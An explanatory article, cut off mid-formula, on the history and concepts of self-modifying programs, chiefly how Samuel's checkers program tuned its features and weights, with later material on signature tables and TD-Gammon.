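# Self-improving programs, from Samuel's checkers player to agents that rewrite their own code, and whether self-modification needs creativity or self-awareness

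## What does it mean for a program to improve itself?

A self-improving program changes something that governs its own later behaviour and then does its job better. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand, and proposed writing a simpler "child machine" and teaching it. Five years later, the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth, which many people treat as the birth of artificial intelligence, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Hall (2007) describes both proposals in *Self-improving AI*. By the end of that decade, Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its own scoring formula until it could beat him. More recently, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, gathered 1,250 papers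 from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement.

People have long disagreed about whether a program needs imagination or some awareness of itself to improve itself, largely because terms such as "self-improvement" have several meanings. "Self-modification" is a plainer term. A program modifies itself when it changes a number, a rule, its code or its way of learning, and the change affects what it does later. Calling that change an improvement is a judgement that requires a measure. In Chen and colleagues' definition, "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

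A program can modify itself using ordinary computer operations. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on. The first electronic one ran at Manchester on 21 June 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a chronology of his life. An instruction that writes a number into memory can overwrite a setting that the program will read later, and in principle it can overwrite another instruction. Modern operating systems often block a program from altering its own running code, but the program can still write a new version to a file and run it.

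### The loop: propose, test, keep or discard

Take a checkers program that has to give each board position a score. It measures two features, that is, two properties of the position that it takes into account: piece advantage (its own pieces minus the opponent's) and mobility (its own legal moves minus the opponent's). It then computes

score = piece advantage + *w* × mobility

This formula is the program's evaluation function. The weight *w* is a parameter, an adjustable number inside the program. A small change in *w* can reverse a decision. Suppose a move leaves the program one piece ahead but with three fewer available moves than its opponent. At *w* = 0.1 the position scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the program chooses it over an even position, which scores 0. At *w* = 0.4 it scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the program chooses the even position instead.

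Now let the program set *w* for itself. It plays 100 games against a fixed opponent, adds 0.1 to the weight, plays 100 more, and keeps the new value only if it won more games. With invented numbers:

| Value of *w* | Games won out of 100 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | starts here |
| 0.2 | 55 | keeps the change |
| 0.3 | 61 | keeps the change |
| 0.4 | 57 | discards it and goes back to 0.3 |
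| 0.9 | 70 | never tries it |

The metric for improvement is the number of games won. It is noisy, since luck alone moves the count by about five either way in 100 games. A result of 57 against 61 therefore proves little, and a more reliable loop would play more games before rejecting 0.4. The value 0.3 is a local maximum, so the loop stops there because both neighbouring values do worse, although a better setting exists further away.

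The loop needs very little information about checkers beyond the rules, the two features and the final result. Marvin Minsky made the same point about learning by reward in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field. The "Trainer" that gives the rewards doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, as long as it can detect success or relative improvement.

Minsky also specified that such a loop needs a comparator, which picks the better of two trials. Its comparisons must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Counting wins against one fixed opponent guarantees this, but matches between successive versions of a program do not, because the program can cycle through the same three versions forever, each beating the one before it. A comparator alone does no better than trying everything, so the search space also needs some structure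 that indicates where to look next. The number line provides this for *w*, because good values tend to lie near other good values.

Given that structure, the program can use what Minsky called hill-climbing. It tests a small step in each parameter, moves in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. This method is appealing because each round takes few trials. With 20 weights and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, but testing one step up and one step down in every weight takes only 40 trials.

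The method's best-known weakness is local maxima, but Minsky thought another was more fundamental. In many hard problems, most small changes have no effect and a few have an enormous one, so the landscape consists of flat tablelands separated by cliffs. He called this the "mesa phenomenon". A loop that takes small steps wanders on such a landscape without learning anything.

Another problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier choice or component deserves the credit or blame for a result. This is trivial with a single weight, but with 20 weights and dozens of moves in a game, a win alone is not enough to tell which of them were responsible. Samuel wrote in an epilogue to *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980) that his program had to credit or debit all its parameters more or less indiscriminately.

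Both difficulties get worse for program code. Minsky's example was a system by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them on very simple tasks, and rewarded the individual instructions that appeared in successful ones. The system took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is rarely good or bad by itself, that the credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and that changing one instruction at a time was too small a step to make progress.

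### Five things a program can change

The checkers player above changes one number, but it could change much more. The possible changes form a rough order, from those that keep most of the author's design to those that keep the least.

1. Its parameters. The weight on mobility goes from 0.1 to 0.3, and the formula keeps its shape.
2. Its choice of features. The program drops mobility and counts control of the centre, picking from a list that its author supplied or, much harder, constructing a property that nobody had listed.
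3. Its rules or code. It rewrites the routine that looks ahead through possible moves, or makes mobility count only when few pieces remain. Present-day agents do something similar. Such an agent consists of a language model, a neural network trained on text that can write prose and code, inside a scaffold (Chen and colleagues say "harness"), the ordinary code that gives the model its tools, memory and procedure; and the agent can edit the scaffold.
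4. Its learning procedure. The step of 0.1, the 100 games per test and the habit of starting from the last good value are all choices. A program that switches to larger steps when it gets stuck has changed how it learns.
5. The metric itself. It stops counting games won and starts counting, say, pieces captured.

The distinctions between these kinds of change are not sharp. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect, so moving the weight away from zero amounts to adding a feature. If a program starts counting captured pieces only because wins are too rare to learn from, and wins remain the final test, the change is better described as a new learning procedure than as a new goal.

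Replacing the final test is stranger than the other changes, because no obvious test remains for judging the replacement. If the program judges the new metric by the old one, the old one is still the final test. If it judges the new metric by its own standard, any metric passes. A player that adopts "games lost" as its aim can get a perfect score by losing every game. Minsky saw the danger in a machine that learns which signals usually accompany reward and then rewards itself for them. He wrote that such a machine could become independent of its trainer, but its values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

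A program can perform better without changing itself. A checkers program that spends ten minutes on a move instead of ten seconds will probably play a better move, but it starts the next game unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that systems already in use improve: through a change of state (parameters, prompts or stored memory) or through extra computing that typically leaves no trace. Only a change of state is self-modification in the sense used here. Niu and colleagues point out that the two can reinforce each other, for instance when a program searches for a long time, finds good answers and then trains on them.

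Recursive self-improvement is a narrower notion, in which a change also makes the system better at finding the next change. A better learning procedure is the clear case, as long as it finds better changes and not just different ones. A better mobility weight or feature improves the program's checkers but not its procedure for tuning weights. Self-play, where a program learns from games against itself or an earlier version, is a mild exception because a stronger player provides harder practice, although the tuning procedure stays the same.

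Changing a program's code can make it better at its task, better at improving itself, or both. An improved move-search routine only helps a checkers player choose moves. But a program whose task is programming can use the same code to do its job and to write its next modification, so one good edit can help with both. This is why people worry about recursion in coding agents and not in checkers players. A new metric changes which modifications count as improvements, but doesn't by itself make a program better at finding them.

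Chen and colleagues' main distinction is instead between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed standard to improve against. They classified nearly all of their 1,250 papers as bounded, using keyword rules and a single annotator. But recursion and open-endedness are separate properties. A checkers program could get better at finding improvements while still aiming only to beat one opponent, and it would have nothing left to improve once it won 100 games out of 100. Hall asks whether there is some level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Recursion does not guarantee that either, since each gain might be smaller than the last.

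Systems also differ in how independent they are. A person may review every change, audit the results of an automatic test, or not be involved at all, and any of the five kinds of change can occur under any of these arrangements.

### What "creative" might mean

Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by refusing to define his terms by common usage. Otherwise, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a more definite one. The terms "creative" and "self-aware" need similar treatment.

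The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The idea can be new to whoever has it, which she calls P-creativity (for psychological), or new in human history, which she calls H-creativity. A program that rediscovers what every strong checkers player knows has found something new only in the first sense.

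Boden then distinguishes three ways of arriving at such ideas. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Shakespeare did when he had sleep knit up a ravelled sleeve. Another is to explore an existing style of thought, a "conceptual space" with its own rules, which she compares to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. The most radical is to transform the space by changing its rules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, uses the chemist Kekulé as her example. He had to drop the constraint that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring.

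How much of this applies to self-modification depends heavily on where the boundaries of the space lie. Boden concedes that no sharp line separates exploring from transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also reports Wiggins's objection that transformation is only exploration one level up, in a space of possible rules. She answers that exploration leaves all the starting rules alone and transformation does not. That works for a given set of rules, but the difficulty remains for a program that rewrites itself, because the procedure that does the rewriting may stay fixed throughout. Boden's own example is the genetic algorithm, which varies and selects candidate solutions in imitation of evolution and can change other rules while remaining unchanged itself.

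Her third condition is harder to meet than the other two. She writes that programs can make transformations fairly easily, but that it is hard to state what is valuable clearly enough for the program to judge the results. In checkers the rules of the game provide that standard, while in painting a person usually still has to choose.

Some writers use "creativity" more loosely. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) argued against the view that you only get out of a computer what you put in. They had in mind a machine that derives its own solutions from an internal model of its world and extends that model with experience. A program could do this without transforming a conceptual space, so it could count as creative by their standard but not by one that requires a discovery like Kekulé's.

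### What "self-aware" might mean

At least five different things go by this name, and a program can have some without the others.

The most literal sense is access to its own code, where the program can read, and perhaps write, the instructions or settings that make it work. The checkers player has a little of this access, since it can reach *w*. An agent that can open every file of its scaffold has far more, though it may not understand what is in them.

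A program monitors its own performance by keeping track of how well it is doing. Tallying games won is a form of monitoring, and the loop could not run without it.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it can use to predict or plan its own behaviour. Minsky described a model as "a sort of active description", which reflects the structure of a thing and also works a little like a machine. A checkers player with a self-model could predict, before playing any games, that raising *w* will make it give up pieces for freedom of movement. The player in the table has no self-model, so it has to play the 100 games to find out.

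A system introspects when it reports on its own internal states by accessing them, rather than by guessing from its outward behaviour. The source of the report matters as much as its accuracy, so a language model that explains its answer by repeating the reasons people usually give is not introspecting, even when the explanation happens to be right.

Finally, conscious experience means that there is something it is like to be the system. The other four describe what a system can do, and an engineer can at least try to test for them. Conscious experience does not obviously follow from them, but it does come up in arguments about creativity. Among the common objections to creative machines, Boden lists the claim that a machine is not conscious and has no desires or values, so it cannot appreciate or judge what it produces.

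So whether a program needs creativity or self-awareness to improve itself may depend on which of the five kinds of change it makes and on which sense of those terms the speaker has in mind. If the programmer decided that mobility was worth measuring, the loop may have worked without creativity only because a person had already supplied it. One program that makes a given kind of change successfully without a self-model is enough to refute the claim that this kind of change needs one, but it doesn't show whether a self-model would have helped.

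## How did Samuel's checkers program tune its own parameters?

Arthur Samuel didn't have time to test each weight by playing whole games. His computer, an IBM 704, usually spent about 30 seconds on a move, and his test games averaged 68 moves, so a hundred games would have taken more than 56 hours. That would have tested one change to one of the program's 16 weights. To get an error signal after every move instead, he made the program compare two scores from its own formula, the one it gave a position at one turn and the one it reached a turn later by looking further ahead.

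*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how Samuel's program learned. He developed it in his spare time. A version that played without learning ran on an IBM machine in 1952, and he finished the first version that learned in 1955. He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He estimated that exploring every path through the game would still involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, far too many to search completely. But checkers has fixed rules, a definite goal and one obvious sign of progress, which is having more pieces than the opponent.

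### Looking ahead and scoring

To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, and then scored the positions at the ends of these lines. It assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that led to the lowest score for the program. Suppose that move A allows two replies, leading to scores of +8 and −5, while move B allows two replies, leading to +2 and +3. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −5 and B with the reply that leads to +2, so A is worth −5, B is worth +2, and the program plays B.

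This procedure is called minimax. It works backwards from the end positions, taking the highest score wherever the program is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. The resulting score for the starting position, +2 in this case, is the backed-up score.

The program normally searched at least three ply ahead, where one ply is a single move by either side. It searched deeper, up to a limit of 20 ply, when a capture or an exchange was pending, so that it would not score a position in which one side had just taken a piece and the other was about to take one back.

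The score was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

*P* is the piece-advantage term, in which a king counts for one and a half ordinary men. Each *f* is a feature and each *w* its weight, as in the earlier example with mobility. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a legal move, which the program tested for separately. The formula supplied intermediate goals. If the search found no win, the program tried to gain pieces, and if it found no way to do that, it tried to improve its position.

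### Rote learning

Samuel's simpler method of learning did not change the formula. He chose the weights for its four features by trying several sets on published games between masters. At each move, the program counted the legal moves it rated below the master's choice (*L*) and above it (*H*), and Samuel compared the sets by (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*). The worst set scored 0.2. The one he adopted scored about 0.6, so the program rated about four moves below the master's for every one it rated above.

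The program then saved the positions it met in play, together with their backed-up scores. Reusing these scores reduced computing time somewhat, but the greater benefit was that the program could look further ahead. Suppose it always searches three ply ahead, and one line of its search ends at a position it saved in an earlier game. The stored score already reflects the three ply beyond that position, so the program in effect searches six ply along that line. If that score decides the move, the program saves the new starting position with its six-ply score, and a later search that ends at this position can in effect reach nine ply.

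The stored scores caused a problem in won positions. Two kings can beat one king from almost any arrangement, so after enough play the program would have stored every such arrangement as a win. Every move would then look equally good, and the program could move its kings around without ever finishing the game. Samuel solved this by reducing the score slightly for each ply it was passed back, so a win in three moves scored higher than a win in nine, and a distant loss scored higher than a near one. He called this a sense of direction, and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

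Because storage was limited, the program also deleted saved positions that grew too old. It added one to every position's age after about 20 moves of play and halved a position's age whenever it used that position.

The memory tape eventually held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Openings recur from game to game, and relatively few endings are possible with only a handful of pieces. Middle-game positions vary so much that stored ones seldom came up again. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game substantially would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated the program a "rather better-than-average novice".

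### Alpha and Beta

Rote learning is a form of self-modification, since the stored scores alter later moves, but it does not change the features the program uses to evaluate a position or their weights. Samuel's other method, which he called learning by generalisation, changed both. It needed very little memory because the program stored the revised formula instead of the positions.

Samuel first had one program learn while playing both sides, with little success. So he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula during play, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received a copy of Alpha's current formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark.

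Samuel took three black marks as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, so the program then set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. He called this change "fairly drastic and arbitrary". It was meant to get Alpha out of local maxima, because removing the most influential feature changes the formula a lot, though not necessarily for the better. Samuel could also restore an earlier formula by hand when the learning went wrong.

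### How Alpha corrected its weights

During a game, Alpha could evaluate a position only with its scoring polynomial, which was what Samuel wanted to improve. He acknowledged this logical difficulty.

He got round this by using the look-ahead. Even with a poor formula, the score backed up from a search is usually more trustworthy than the same formula's immediate score, so Alpha could use the backed-up score as a target. A search that reached the end of the game would show who had won, and the quality of the formula would not matter. A shorter search might still show that the program was about to lose a piece.

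Each time Alpha moved, it saved the score of the position, including what every feature contributed. After the opponent's reply, it searched ahead from the new position and calculated

delta = backed-up score now − score remembered from the previous turn

A positive delta suggests the remembered score was too low, so the features that had raised it deserved more weight. A negative delta suggests either that the score was too high or that Alpha had chosen a bad move, so the features that had lowered the score deserved more weight.

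Alpha did not add these corrections directly to the weights. For each feature it kept a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that recorded how often the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. If the signs matched on a given move, the update was

*C*(new) = *C*(old) − (*C*(old) − 1)/*N*

and if they differed, it was

*C*(new) = *C*(old) − (*C*(old) + 1)/*N*

Samuel wrote both as a single formula with a ± sign. If *N* is the number of times the feature has been in use, *C* is the average of all the matches (+1) and mismatches (−1) so far. In practice he restricted *N* to powers of two, from 16 to 256. The lower limit prevented a new feature from jumping to a perfect correlation after one lucky move. The upper limit kept the weight of each new move from shrinking toward zero, so old results gradually lost influence.

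Alpha then turned the correlations into weights. It gave the feature with the largest correlation a fixed maximum weight and the others smaller weights based on the ratios between correlations. If one feature's correlation was between *n* and *n* + 1 times another's, its weight was 2ⁿ times as large. A negative correlation reversed the sign of the feature.

This example uses invented numbers for one move with three features. The pieces are even, the maximum weight is 16, and *N* is 16. The remembered score is 32 − 16 + 4 = 20. On its next turn, Alpha searches ahead and gets a backed-up score of 36, so delta is +16.

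| | Mobility | Centre control | Advancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Old weight | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to the score | +32 | −16 | +4 |
| Old correlation | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Same sign as delta? | yes | no | yes |
| New correlation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| New weight | 16 | 2 | 4 |

The new correlation for centre control is 0.21 − (0.21 + 1)/16, or about 0.13. Mobility's correlation was 1.9 times centre control's, which gave it 2¹ = 2 times the weight. It is now about 3.3 times centre control's, which gives it 2³ = 8 times the weight.

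With the new weights, the remembered position would score 32 − 4 + 16 = 44. The old score was 16 points below the target and the new one is 8 points above it, so the correction overshot. Mobility and advancement gained credit because their signs happened to match. Samuel later admitted that the method assigned credit this indiscriminately.

The example follows the rule in Samuel's text, but the weights he printed in an appendix do not. In that appendix, a feature with a correlation of 0.45 has a weight of 2¹⁸, and one with a correlation of 0.10 has a weight of 2⁴. The correlations differ by a factor of 4.5, so the stated rule would make the first weight 16 times the second, but the printed weight is 16,384 times as large. The printed exponents are roughly proportional to the correlations, so the program that produced them probably used a different rule. Both rules make the weights differ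 far more than the correlations do, which was Samuel's stated purpose.

If the number of pieces was about to change, Alpha doubled the adjustment to each correlation, and if delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss, Alpha quadrupled it. If delta was smaller than a threshold, normally the average of the current weights, Alpha changed nothing. Only about 20 moves in a game led to a correction.

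### Replacing features

The program could also exchange features. Samuel supplied a list of 38, not counting piece advantage, with 16 active at any time and 22 in reserve. After each move, the program gave a mark to the active feature with the lowest correlation. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top, which started with a correlation of zero.

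On average, this replaced one feature every eight moves, so a rejected feature was tried again after about 8 × 22 = 176 moves. This helped because a feature's performance depended on which other features were in the formula. One that added nothing alongside a similar feature might become useful after the similar one was removed.

Twenty-seven of the features were simple properties of the board. The others combined two properties and took the value 1 only when a particular condition held, for instance when a side was ahead in one property but not in the other. Without these combined features, a weighted sum could not give mobility more weight in some situations than in others. Covering every pair of the 27 simple features would have required 1,404 combinations, so Samuel included only a few.

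### The weight that Alpha could not change

Alpha could not touch the piece-advantage term. Samuel fixed it by hand for two reasons.

One reason was that this term determined which game the program learned to play. If Samuel had reversed its sign, the program would have treated losing pieces as progress. It would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to get rid of one's own pieces, and the learning procedure would have made it better at that game. Comparing a remembered score with a backed-up score cannot reveal the mistake, because the two can agree equally well in either game.

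The other reason, which Samuel put in a footnote, was that a program rewarded for agreement between its scores can get perfect agreement by measuring something irrelevant. His example was a count of the squares on the board. If the formula contains nothing else, every position scores 32, and a search of any depth also returns 32. Delta is 32 − 32 = 0 on every move, so the program has no error to correct. But the formula doesn't distinguish won positions from lost ones, so the program has no basis for choosing between moves.

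With the fixed term added and one man worth 100 points, an even position still scores 100 × 0 + 32 = 32. If the search shows that the opponent can win a man by force, the backed-up score is −100 + 32 = −68, and delta is −100. Counting squares no longer removes the error. To reduce it, the formula needs features that change before pieces are lost, such as a man with no protection behind it. The fixed term ties the scores to gains and losses of pieces on the board, which the program cannot redefine.

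The program also used game results as a check, giving Alpha black marks for losing to Beta. This check was slow and crude because each game produced only one result, which did not show which weight to change.

### Two series of games

Samuel tested the procedure in a first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta. Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally, and won 16 games and lost 12.

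| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes among the leading features | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 and 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 and 1 | at least 8 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 and 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 and 5 | at least 4 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results in the last seven games, when the quality of play was highest. Whenever Beta lost, it took over Alpha's formula, so Alpha's opponent was improving too. The total of 16 wins to 12 is therefore almost no evidence of how well either played, and the human opponents' comments are more informative.

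The learning was fast but unstable. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel had already removed one source of instability during development. The program had been comparing scores calculated before a correction with scores calculated after it, so delta partly measured the change in weights. This made the weights oscillate, much as an electrical circuit does when its feedback arrives too late. He fixed this by having the program recalculate the remembered score after every correction.

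After the first series, Samuel made four more repairs, including one to deal with bad play by the opponent. When the opponent blundered, Alpha's prospects improved, delta was positive, and Alpha rewarded features that had nothing to do with the blunder. Samuel therefore made the corrections for positive deltas milder. If the remembered score was positive, Alpha now adjusted only the features that had lowered it, and if the score was negative, only those that had raised it. In the worked example, only the weight for centre control would have changed, falling to 4 instead of 2.

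He also slowed the replacement of features from one every eight moves to one every 32, because new features had been dominating the formula on too little evidence. He required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its formula, since Alpha could win a single game by luck or through an early advantage that lasted even as its formula got worse.

The remaining fix concerned credit assignment. Because Alpha ignored small deltas, it learned mainly from positions just before a spectacular gain and skipped the quiet positions where earlier moves had set it up. Samuel had the program keep an old score until the difference grew large enough to count, then correct the features of that older position. He recognised that credit, which had often come too late in the game, could now come too early. To partly compensate, he had the program run a short search before recording each score so that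 pending captures did not distort it.

In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel saw the drop in losses as a sign of greater stability, but he warned against a strict comparison with the earlier series. Beta now copied Alpha less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some of the games. Alpha therefore faced a weaker opponent, which probably accounts for some of the extra wins. It also had a head start, since Samuel chose the initial features from the results of the first series, although he did not carry over their weights.

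The record of the weights is better evidence that the procedure worked. Many features started this series with weights of the wrong sign, and the program had reversed those signs after 13 or 14 games. The weights began to settle after 31 or 32 games. By the end of 42 games, Alpha had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. Another 20 games changed some weights significantly but left the overall pattern the same. Samuel still cautioned that he had not played enough games to show that the procedure was completely stable, or that it would find the best weights.

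Tuning its weights gave the program nearly the opposite strengths from rote learning. It soon played a good middle game, but its openings were often weak and unconventional. After 28 games it still had not learned to beat one king with two when the lone king sat in a double corner, one of the two corners where it is hardest to trap. That win takes a long, specific series of moves, and general weights are little help in finding it. Samuel suggested combining the two methods, for instance by storing positions only after the weights had settled. Otherwise, every change of weights would make the stored scores out of date.

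### Did the program beat its author?

Samuel claimed in his abstract that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and a "redundant and incomplete" list of features whose signs and weights were unknown.

The 1959 paper reports no games between Samuel and his program, so the claim rests on his own judgement and on the comments of other players. The figure of 8 to 10 hours is plausible, because at 30 seconds a move that is enough for about 14 to 18 games of average length, and by then the amateurs were finding the program tricky. Outplaying Samuel also did not require great skill, since his 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player".

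So the program probably did outplay Samuel, but outplaying an expert is much harder. In 1959 he claimed only that such methods could "greatly outperform an average person".

### The champion who was not a champion

The program's much greater reputation comes largely from one game. In 1962 a later version beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter introduced him as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". But Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind the later checkers program Chinook, says in an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* that Nealey had made his name by beating local players and had not played in any of the leading tournaments. Nealey did win the Connecticut championship, but in 1966, four years after the game.

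Schaeffer also had Chinook analyse the moves. The position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he took the last guard off his back row and allowed the program a free king. The program's 25th move is described in Samuel's notes as a masterstroke that made victory certain, but Schaeffer calls it a terrible blunder because it gave Nealey a chance to get a king and draw, which he missed. Nealey later wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending, but Schaeffer disagrees.

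Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post the following year. Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

The program did no better against the strongest players. Schaeffer writes that Samuel took it to the 1966 world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it played four games against each and lost all eight. In his 1967 paper, Samuel instead describes a 1965 match in which Hellman won all four games by mail but only drew one hurried game over the board. Both accounts may refer to the same four losses to Hellman. Samuel adds that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten current versions of the program twice. By then Samuel had deepened its search and was replacing the weighted sum with lookup tables he called signature tables, but he wrote that it still could not outplay masters.

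The program's inflated reputation outlasted these results. In 1979 one author called an improved version "virtually unbeatable". *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a University of Texas at Austin course page, still describes the 1959 program as playing "at championship level". It also states that the program rewarded or punished its weights according to whether it won or lost, but in the 1959 design Alpha corrected them during the game using delta. According to Schaeffer, researchers neglected checkers for more than 25 years because of the belief that Samuel had solved it. In 1992 he asked a representative of Canada's research funding agency why it had rejected his checkers proposal, and the man asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

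Samuel himself made no such claim. In May 1977 a 1970 version of his program played two games against a new program by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University, who had built in as much human knowledge of checkers as they could. The Duke program appeared to be winning both games when time ran out, though later analysis suggested one might have ended in a draw. Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, wrote that neither program had yet beaten the very best human players. He still expected that a program would need some form of machine learning to beat them.

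## Who chose the features, and can later programs find their own?

Samuel chose the features himself. His checkers program used 16 at a time and could pick them only from his list of 38. In 1959 he expected readers to object that this was too simple and that the program should generate its own features. He replied that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised".

Samuel supplied the rules, the look-ahead search, the value of a piece, the candidate features and the procedure for correcting weights. The program found which features to use, whether each one helped or hurt, and how much weight to give it. It had a lot to search, since there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, even before setting any weights. But if Samuel's list lacked an important property of the board, the program could not add it, however much it practiced.

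Samuel knew that the list was imperfect. Ideally the features would not have overlapped, but he thought nobody understood checkers well enough to define such a set, so he included many and hoped that together they covered everything. Many were vaguely connected to ideas that experts used. He could not define other expert ideas precisely enough to program them. He found a few features more or less by accident, including a measure of how far the pieces were spread from one of the board's diagonals.

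By 1967 Samuel had consulted some of the world's best checkers players for help with features, but he reported that they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge" in words. He put the program's inability to generate features first among its defects, and said he had made no progress on it.

### Combining the features he had

Samuel did make progress on how the program combined its features. A weighted sum largely ignores how features affect one another, so Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, suggested replacing it with what Samuel called signature tables.

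A feature might be +1 if only the program controls its back row, −1 if only the opponent does, and 0 otherwise. Five such features have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and a signature table stores a separate learned value for each. Controlling the back row can therefore be worth a lot or nothing, depending on the other four features.

Samuel's test version divided 27 features into nine groups of three, each with its own table. The outputs of these nine tables went into three more tables, whose outputs went into a final table that scored the position. The program used a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game. Each set had 1,663 entries, compared with 27 weights for a weighted sum of the features, so the program had about 10,000 values to learn in total.

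Learning from play was too slow to fill so many entries, so Samuel used a library of about 250,000 positions from master games. If a master had rejected eight legal moves, the program gave eight credits to the combinations produced by the chosen move and one debit to the combinations produced by each rejected move. The value of an entry was (credits − debits)/(credits + debits). The program could process 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual games.

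Samuel compared the two methods by how well they agreed with the masters. He used the same formula as in 1959, (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*), but now counted a tie with the master's move against the program. The program looked only one move ahead unless a capture was pending.

| Master moves analysed | Signature tables | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 2,705 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 10,762 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
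| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 173,091 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A score of 0.26 means the program rated 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, and a score of 0.48 means it rated 74% below. The sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving until about 175,000. In a separate test on 895 moves, the tables ranked the master's choice first 38% of the time and first or second 64% of the time.

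Each combination in a table works as a small feature, so the program did some of the work that Samuel had done by hand in 1959, when he wrote a few combined features. But he still chose the 27 properties and decided which ones to group, and the masters' games now supplied the standard of a good move. He concluded that a program that generated its own features was "as far in the future as it seemed to be in 1959".

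### How a network can build a feature

Samuel had mentioned another approach in his first paper, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks people could build or simulate were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He instead designed the structure himself, which he considered much more efficient, although he would have to reprogram it for every new application. The programs that later found their own features used networks.

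A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

Suppose a hidden unit in a checkers network has two inputs, with weights 4 and −4, and a constant of −2. The first input is 1 if the player has a man on a certain square, and the second is 1 if another of the player's men protects that man from behind.

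| Man on the square? | Man behind it? | Total | Output after squashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | yes | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| no | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| no | yes | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0.00 |

The unit's output is high only when the man is unprotected, so the unit now measures a feature that nobody listed. With other weights, it would measure something else, or nothing useful. Finding a feature now means adjusting weights, which programs could already do. Credit assignment remains difficult because the procedure has to correct weights that affect the final score only indirectly, through other units.

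### Learning backgammon from the bare board

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned backgammon by playing itself. In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board according to dice rolls and can send the opponent's exposed checkers back. Tesauro's earlier network, Neurogammon, learned from experts' games and used features he had designed by hand. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His first experiments with TD-Gammon used neither expert games nor hand-designed features. The network's input was only the number of checkers at each location, and all its weights started at random values.

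The network estimated the outcome of the game after every move, and the learning rule compared each estimate with the next one:

change in weights = α(*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ)(*g*ₜ + λ*g*ₜ₋₁ + λ²*g*ₜ₋₂ + …)

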